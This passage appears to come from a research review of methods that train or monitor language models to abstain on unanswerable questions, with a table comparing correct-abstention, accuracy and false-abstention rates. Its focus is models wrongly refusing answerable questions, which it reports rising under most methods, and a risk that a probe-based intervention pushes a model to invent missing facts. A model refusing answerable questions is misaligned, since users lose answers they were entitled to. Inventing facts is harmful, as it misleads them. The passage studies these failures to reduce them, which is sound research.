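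When the monitor wrongly judges that an answerable question lacks information, the software inserts a false claim into the prompt: "There are signs that this question may lack sufficient information". The model then has to reject a statement in its own instructions. Liu and colleagues did not report how often it failed to do so. Their accuracy figures don't show this either, because the models failed to solve 30% to 40% of the answerable SUM problems anyway, and a false refusal that replaces a wrong answer leaves accuracy unchanged.

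Tsvilodub and colleagues measured wrongful abstention when they reran the method on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with more varied questions. The monitored model wrongly abstained at a rate of 33.3%, and it was no better at abstaining correctly than the unmonitored model (79.2% versus 79.4%). The result may understate what the probe can do, because a rival team implemented this version of the method and the prompt already included an instruction to stop if information was missing. Still, it shows that a probe and threshold that work on one kind of question need to be tested again on another.

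The monitor could also be used in reverse, to reduce hallucinated refusals. If the model abstains but the probe rates the question as answerable, the software could cut the trace before the claim that something is missing and let the model continue from there. None of these studies tried this. If the probe wrongly rated an unanswerable question as answerable, the intervention could push the model to invent the missing fact.

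### How the methods compare

The arrows show the change from the original model to the trained or monitored one.

| Method | What is rewarded or monitored | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | Correct answers, and abstentions that name the gap; penalty for false abstention | 9.4% → 68.1% | 48.8% → 57.2% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| JTS, DeepSeek 14B | Judgement before solving, and acting on it; same penalty | 18.6% → 88.5% | 91.8% → about 80% | 0.0% → 7.6% |
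| JTS, Qwen3 30B | As above | 21.1% → 72.4% | 97.5% → about 88% | 0.0% → 5.3% |
| SURE | Accuracy, and stopping soon after finding a gap | Up 15 to 18 points | Down 3 points | 18.4% after training, one model only |
| AskBench training | Questions that cover the missing details | Asked on vague tasks: 64.7% → 94.1% | Up on all four exam sets | Asked on clear tasks: 0% → 37.5% |
| Monitoring by Liu and colleagues, on SUM | Internal signs that the question is unanswerable | 16.9–54.2% → 60.9–78.2% | Changed by −2.5 to +0.7 points | Not reported; 33.3% in a rerun by Tsvilodub and colleagues |

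The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and questions differ. Abstain-R1 has a higher false-abstention rate than JTS, for example, but it started from a much weaker model that already declined nearly a fifth of the answerable questions. None of the studies compared a reasoning prompt with a direct one, so they can't show whether any method reduces the false refusals that a reasoning prompt causes.

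False abstention rose in every comparison that gives a rate before and after the full method. Only the Abstain-R1 variant trained without unanswerable questions sharply reduced it, and that variant also almost never abstained when it should have. Liang and colleagues tried training mixes with about 30% unanswerable questions and with none. A developer who mainly wants fewer false refusals could try shares in between, such as 5% or 10%, and keep the penalty for false abstention.
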